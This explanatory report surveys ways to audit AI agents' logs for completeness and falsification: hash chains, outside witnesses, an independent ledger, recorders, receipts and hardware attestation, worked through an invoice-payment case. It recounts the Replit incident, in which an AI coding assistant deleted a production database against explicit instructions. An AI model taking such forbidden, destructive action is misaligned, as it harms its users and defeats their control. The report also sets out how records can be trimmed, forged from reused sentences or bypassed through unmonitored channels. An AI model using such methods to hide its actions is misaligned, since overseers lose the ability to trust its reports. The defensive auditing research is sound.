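| The graph alone | 0 of 90 |
| The graph and the conditions of the replay | 60 of 90 |
| The graph, the conditions and the results of verification checks | 90 of 90 |

In another test, a tool timed out in 40 cases, but the graph contained no trace of the timeouts. A detector that used only the graph classed all 40 as benign.

Both results follow fairly directly from how the researchers built the tests, since comparing two graphs can't reveal a difference that neither graph contains. It is more worrying that the detector classified the cases as harmless when it should have reported that it couldn't determine whether they were. If the accounts agent had tried to check the new account with the bank and the check had timed out without being recorded, this kind of comparison could also treat the run as normal.

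The held-out test data had no critical cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether the system would catch the most serious violations. The processing time looks manageable. On public records of business processes, the median rose from 0.79 seconds for 500 cases to 8.89 seconds for 5,000, so it grew only slightly faster than the number of cases.

### A real incident from the public record

In July 2025, an AI coding assistant on the Replit platform deleted a live production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Solozobov included the incident in his pilot to see how much an outsider could reconstruct. He had no access to Replit's logs and worked from public reporting, mainly an entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

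He reconstructed four events: the user's prompt, the model's response, the command to delete the database, and the deletion. Their order comes from the public record, but their timestamps are placeholders. The same program then graded the result.

| Property | Grade from public information |
|---|---|
| Action taken | Full |
| Operator's identity | Full |
| Inputs | Partial |
| State afterwards | Partial |
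| Policy applied | None |
| Limits of authority | None |
| Model's reasoning | Opaque |

The score was 42.9%, the same as for the two weakest vendor samples. Nobody doubted what the assistant had done, but the public record did not show whose authority it had acted on, which policy applied or why the model issued the command. Replit's own logs may answer some of these questions, so the grades reflect only what the public could establish.

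The grade of "None" for policy means that the four events included no record of a policy in force. According to the reports, the assistant had explicit instructions not to make the change, which is enough to conclude that it disobeyed them. But without that record, an outsider couldn't tell whether Replit had a rule or a technical limit that should have blocked the command, or whether the instructions in the conversation were the only protection.

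## How can an auditor check that nothing was left out?

Any reconstruction of the invoice payment depends on the log being complete, and the firm's own harness wrote it. Vendors often address this worry with a tamper-evident log, usually a hash chain. A chain is good evidence that nobody has edited the entries, but it provides very little evidence that none are missing.

### A chain of four entries

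Suppose the log for 14 March has four entries, each reduced to one number: the 20 results from the search, the 5 documents in the context, the 48 thousand euros in the payment request, and the bank's confirmation code, 9. A toy chain computes each fingerprint $h_j$ from the entry's number $x_j$ and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_j = (7h_{j-1} + x_j) \bmod 97, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

Here "mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97.

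| Entry | Number | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Results returned by the search | 20 | 20 |
| Documents sent to the model | 5 | 48 |
| Payment requested, in thousands of euros | 48 | 93 |
| Bank's confirmation code | 9 | 78 |

Real chains use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

An administrator who wanted to hide the fifteen discarded documents might change the first number from 20 to 5. An auditor would then recompute the first fingerprint from 5, but the fingerprint in the log was computed from 20, so the check would fail. It would also fail if the administrator swapped two entries or cut one out of the middle.

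The administrator could get around this by deleting the search entry and recomputing the rest. That leaves a valid chain of three entries with fingerprints 5, 83 and 8. Dropping the bank's confirmation from the end is even easier, because the first three fingerprints stay the same.

Halo-record, the open-source logging package, detects such deletions with an outside witness, which periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. If the witness had stored "4 entries, 78", neither shortened chain would match. Entries written after the last stored record would not be protected. Help Net Security points out that a witness run by the operator itself proves nothing to a customer.

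If the harness had never logged the search, the chain would have had fingerprints 5, 83 and 8 from the start, and the witness would have stored "3 entries, 8". The file would be identical to the one the administrator made by deleting the entry. An auditor can detect the deletion by comparing the file with the witness's numbers, but can't detect the omission this way because the numbers match.

### Why a log can't prove its own completeness

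Zhao addresses this problem with a proof that compares possible worlds. Each world is one history of the period together with the records it left. Suppose the firm claims that a manager approved every payment to a changed account in March. In one world, the agent made two such payments and a manager approved both. In another, the agent also made a third without approval, and the agent's side left it out of the log. The log lists the same two payments in both worlds.

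An auditor's rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict whether there were two payments or three. "Supported" would be wrong if there were three, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there were two. A sound rule, one that never returns either verdict falsely, must therefore return "undecidable".

If an unrecorded violation could be added to any possible history without changing the independent records, no sound rule can conclude from those records that no violation occurred. Signatures, hash chains and fingerprints held by an outsider don't help, because an action that nobody logged changes none of them. Approvals raise the same problem. If only the agent's chat window logged the manager's click, the same entry could exist even if nobody clicked.

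The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The agent and the team that runs it write their own records. They may leave out an action, but they never invent one.
- An independent writer, such as a bank or a mail gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited side can't alter those records.
- If an independent record shows an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

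Disproving a claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. If the records show one payment to a changed account, and a complete, independent log of approvals contains none that covers it, those records are enough to disprove the claim that every such payment was approved. The auditor can conclude this even if half the other logs are missing.

The assumption that nobody invents entries favors the audited side. The impossibility result holds without it, because dropping the assumption only adds possible worlds. But some contradictions would be weaker, because the agent's own entry would no longer prove that the agent made the payment. The auditor would need the bank's record and some way to link that record to the agent.

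Zhao's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, a complete bank statement would rule out a hidden payment from that account, but not one from an account the auditor didn't know about.

### Omissions in working software

*Hearsay* first examines sixteen open-source agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and finds none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum computed by the same software. The other thirteen kept no such log.

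A language model made these judgments and had to cite a file and line for each. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the other. Human annotators checked a sample of the wider audit but not this finding. The audit left out products whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code.

The researchers then ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Three of the harnesses, aider, cline and opencode, are products for programmers, while SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent are research tools. Each harness attempted each task twice, for up to seven minutes. The researchers made 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

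SWE-agent's records can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, or includes an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, it rejects the whole reply and prompts the model for another, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the saved records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, and 19 of the 28 runs were missing at least one.

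The records were missing some of the model's calls and the responses it received, but no actions in the outside world, because SWE-agent hadn't executed the rejected calls. Suppose the accounts agent had run on a harness like this, and the model had made two calls in one reply, one to email the supplier for confirmation and one to make the payment. The harness would have rejected both. If the model had then repeated only the payment call, the log would not show that it had ever tried to get confirmation.

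The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and 31 of the 33 came from SWE-agent. The problem may therefore be rare in other harnesses, but a reader can't tell from a record whether it is misleading.

### How often readers notice a change

The researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed or added one item in each copy, such as a tool's output. They refined the method until a strong model shown the original and the altered copy side by side couldn't reliably pick the altered one, so the results apply only to careful changes. Three models and a panel of people then judged the copies one at a time.

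| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also suspected two in five of the originals.

Missing replies were harder to detect than a false sentence. In a separate test, the team modified aider to omit the model's reply from the record in 14 runs and add a false sentence about passing tests in 14 others. When asked directly whether each record was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither model could tell records with a missing reply from honest ones. They did better with the false sentence, which Claude flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11.

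When the records were unaltered, the same models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of the Claude runs. But they overestimated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who asks a model to review the logs could therefore get the right diagnosis along with unjustified confidence in it.

### Comparing the log with an independent record

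*Hearsay* proposes a separate ledger that the harness can't write to. A proxy between the harness and the model copies every request and reply. A monitor on the machine logs each process that starts, its exit code (a number that indicates success or failure), and each file that changes.

A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. It looks for omissions, which are text that appears only in the ledger, and for inventions or rewrites, which are text that appears only in the record. The researchers call the second search the reverse check. Because the program matches text, each log format needs a short set of rules, along with exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds.

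| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Aider falsifying its record as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
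| GPT-5.5 runs on cline and opencode, added later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the aider test, the researchers had also added a hash chain to the harness's own record. The chain was valid in all 28 falsified runs.

The false-alarm rate for the DeepSeek runs isn't a fair measurement because the researchers changed the rules after reading the records. Most of the 37 flagged records had the same harmless feature, a final tool output that the harness never sent back to the model. The researchers had exempted this feature for one format in advance, and they later extended the exemption to two more. The 84 GPT-5.5 records are better evidence because the team fixed every rule before they existed. The search for omissions flagged 15 of them, all for genuine gaps in SWE-agent's records. The rules were also strict enough to catch mismatches, since the program flagged all 199 unaltered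 records when the researchers compared them with the ledger of a different task.

The 52 of 56 figure also depends on a correction to the planned scoring script's results. The script found only 3 of the 8 omissions in opencode's records because it misread the exported format. The researchers counted all 8 after decoding the format properly.

They also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 35 entries that reused a genuine sentence passed, while all 65 with newly written text failed. This is a serious gap for payments, because somebody could copy a real approval from one invoice to another. A one-line fix stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but the revised rule also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records.

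The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. The researchers stored repeated snapshots of each run's file, which raised this to 2.78 times. The proxy added a median delay of about 1.2 milliseconds per call.

The proxy copies only what passes between the harness and the model, so it misses a final tool output that the harness never sends to the model. It also can't prevent false data from entering the record. In one experiment, researchers changed failing test results into passes before they reached the model or the record, and the proxy logged the false results. Checking the exit codes exposed the change in all 11 altered runs and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs. But an exit code shows only whether a program reported success, so it wouldn't reveal that somebody had removed a memo from a list of search results. The reverse check also skips the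 prompts that the harness writes, and an operator who controls the ledger could rewrite it.

The researchers built the tool, made the alterations and ran the tests themselves, but they registered their predictions beforehand. Of the 59 predictions for the later experiments, 45 held as written. The results are good evidence that a mechanical comparison can work on short programming tasks, but they provide less support for using it on an accounts agent, whose important events happen in other companies' systems.

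### Other ways to obtain independent evidence

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing recorders at five points that agents can't avoid: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegations of tasks. The agents can't control these recorders, which sign every entry and number the entries in each channel separately. If the tool-call entries run 1, 2, 4, an auditor can see that entry 3 is missing. A missing last entry leaves no gap in the numbering until another entry follows it.

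Sequence numbers reveal missing records only if every event passes through a recorder that numbers it. If an agent acts through an unmonitored channel, the action gets no number and the sequence shows no gap. Sardianos and colleagues therefore require the operator to publish, before the system starts, a signed list of the monitored channels and the known unmonitored ones. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing.

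When a recorder may be dishonest, the proposal relies on comparing records from separate organisations. Without that corroboration, a finding could not name a responsible party. The proposed system has not been built, and the proposal leaves open whether recording at all five points would be affordable in production.

**An agent's software can block an action until the log has its entry.** This is meant to prevent omissions, some of which numbering would reveal only afterwards. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes K-Veritas, a tool that ties the results in a scientific paper to the computation behind them and can also log agents. The operator chooses which actions need an entry, and a remote server signs that choice at the start of the session. A hook in the agent's software then adds an entry to a hash chain before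 each of those actions takes effect. At the end of the session, the server signs the chain's last fingerprint.

Keita and Homan call the result complete "by construction", but only for designated actions. If the operator designates payments but not searches, the log for 14 March would be complete without the query. An entry stored before the payment also can't contain the bank's confirmation. The confirmation needs a second entry afterwards, and blocking the payment until the first entry is stored doesn't guarantee that anyone will write the second.

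For scientific experiments, K-Veritas registers every run with the server, including failures, so that a researcher can't report the best of ten runs and hide the rest. But it can't record work done entirely outside it, so a researcher could still run the other nine without the tool. It also runs on the operator's machine, and its designers acknowledge that it can't stop someone who has tampered with the operating system or firmware.

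The paper gives no figure for how much blocking slows an agent down. If storing an entry took as long as the proxy's delay in *Hearsay*, 200 entries would add about a quarter of a second to a run. If each entry needed a 50-millisecond trip to a remote server, the same 200 entries would add 10 seconds. A log outage would be a bigger problem, since the firm would have to stop its agent or let it act unrecorded.

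A service that receives an agent's request, such as a bank receiving a payment request, can write its own record of it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) builds a protocol called Sello on this idea. The service signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the response, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public append-only log. Neither the agent nor its operator has the signing key, so they can't forge a receipt.

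On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28. These times exclude sending the receipt to a public log, which the service can do in the background after answering the agent.

The owner has to trust the services, because a service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt. The owner also receives no receipts if the agent avoids the services that issue them. An empty log could therefore mean that the agent did nothing or that it acted elsewhere.

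Even when the services are honest, the owner may not get every receipt. Figuera points out that a log operator could return ten matching receipts and withhold ten others, and each returned receipt would still pass its checks. The owner could guard against this by downloading the whole log or by having services publish to several independent logs. The more immediate obstacle is that no service was issuing these receipts in 2026, according to Figuera.

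The model provider receives every request to its model and can keep a copy that the operator can't change. In *Hearsay*, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs matched the ledger byte for byte. For cline and opencode, which use streaming, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316 calls, respectively.

The researchers retrieved the 708 copies within 24 hours, so the test doesn't show that a firm could still retrieve copies weeks after a loss. The copies leave out anything the harness discarded before making the call, and any calls it made to another provider. Because the copies matched what the harness had sent, they wouldn't include instructions that the provider added later.

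**Hardware attestation.** Some processors can produce signed evidence of which software they are running. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes TRACE, an open specification that uses such evidence for agents. The security company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation will oversee it. A TRACE record links the environment where an agent ran to the agent's software, policies, data classifications and tools. TRACE uses an AMD technology that encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud company's administrators can't read it.

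Attestation can prove that an approved version of a program ran unmodified, provided the auditor trusts the chip and its maker. If the approved program were SWE-agent, the evidence would be genuine, but the record could still lack the rejected replies. Somebody would have to examine the program to find out what it leaves out. The claim by OPAQUE's chief executive that TRACE can "prove what [agents] actually did" therefore seems too strong.

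### From actions to information

Most of these designs focus on actions, but the dispute in the invoice case is about what information the agent had, not whether it paid. The evidence an auditor needs depends on which sense of access they are testing.

An independent log at the model boundary can establish what the model was shown. For the call at 10:02, it would contain the five documents and no memo. The harness's own record is less reliable on this point, even when nobody has falsified it. In the DeepSeek runs of *Hearsay*, cline cut seven long tool outputs to 8,000 characters before sending them to the model, but kept the full text in its record. In some GPT-5.5 runs, cline's record instead contained shorter versions of files than the model had received.

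The researchers exempted some of this trimming from the reverse check, because they were looking for falsified records and trimming is normal behaviour. An auditor who wants to know what the model was shown would have to remove that exemption, because trimming kept the memo from the model.

An auditor can't tell from the model-boundary log what the search returned, because the harness cut the memo before calling the model. The auditor also needs a log from the search service that records each query and the full ranked list of results. Comparing the two logs would show that the harness received 20 documents and passed 5 to the model.

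If an outside company ran the search service, it could sign a receipt containing a hash of the list, but someone would still have to keep the list. If the firm ran the service, the service's log would be independent of the harness but not of the firm.

Even a perfect log of the agent's activity wouldn't show what it could have reached, because that depends on the index and the permissions at 10:02. The firm could give an outside witness a fingerprint of the index each time the index changed. If someone then removed the memo from the stored March version in April, that version would no longer match its fingerprint. A log from the server that grants permissions could show whether the agent was allowed to open the memo.

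| What the auditor wants to establish | Independent evidence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | A log of every model call, from a proxy or the provider | Text added by the provider; calls to another model |
| Returned | The search service's log of queries and full results | Files the harness opened directly; searches with another tool |
| Reachable | Dated copies of the index and permissions, with fingerprints held outside the firm | Other document stores the agent could open |

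Zhao's asymmetry between contradiction and support applies here too, and it favours the supplier. The supplier's lawyer can use one authentic entry, the memo in 11th place in the search service's log, to show that the warning reached the harness. If the firm's lawyer claims that no model received the warning, the firm has to account for every route by which a model could have received it.

A single unlogged route is enough to defeat that claim. Suppose the memo reached the harness through the search and went no further. Now suppose instead that the harness also sent the memo to a second model over an unmonitored connection, and went ahead when that model returned no objection. The log of the main model's calls, the search service's log and the stored index could be identical in both cases, in which case no sound rule for judging those records can count the claim as supported.

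None of the methods above is sure to catch an unmonitored connection to a second model. Calls over that connection have no sequence numbers, so omitting them leaves no gap. A block on designated actions would stop the connection only if the operator had designated it. The second model's provider might issue no receipts, and the main provider would have no copy of the call. Hardware attestation could correctly confirm that the approved harness was running, even if that harness contained the code that opened the connection.

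The firm can try to close the unlogged routes instead. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers isolated the harness's network so that its only way out was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. That is practical for a programming agent in a test environment, but the accounts agent also has to reach the document index, the bank and the email system. The firm would need an independent log at each exit and evidence that there were no other exits.

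Even that wouldn't cover text that the model's provider added on its own servers.
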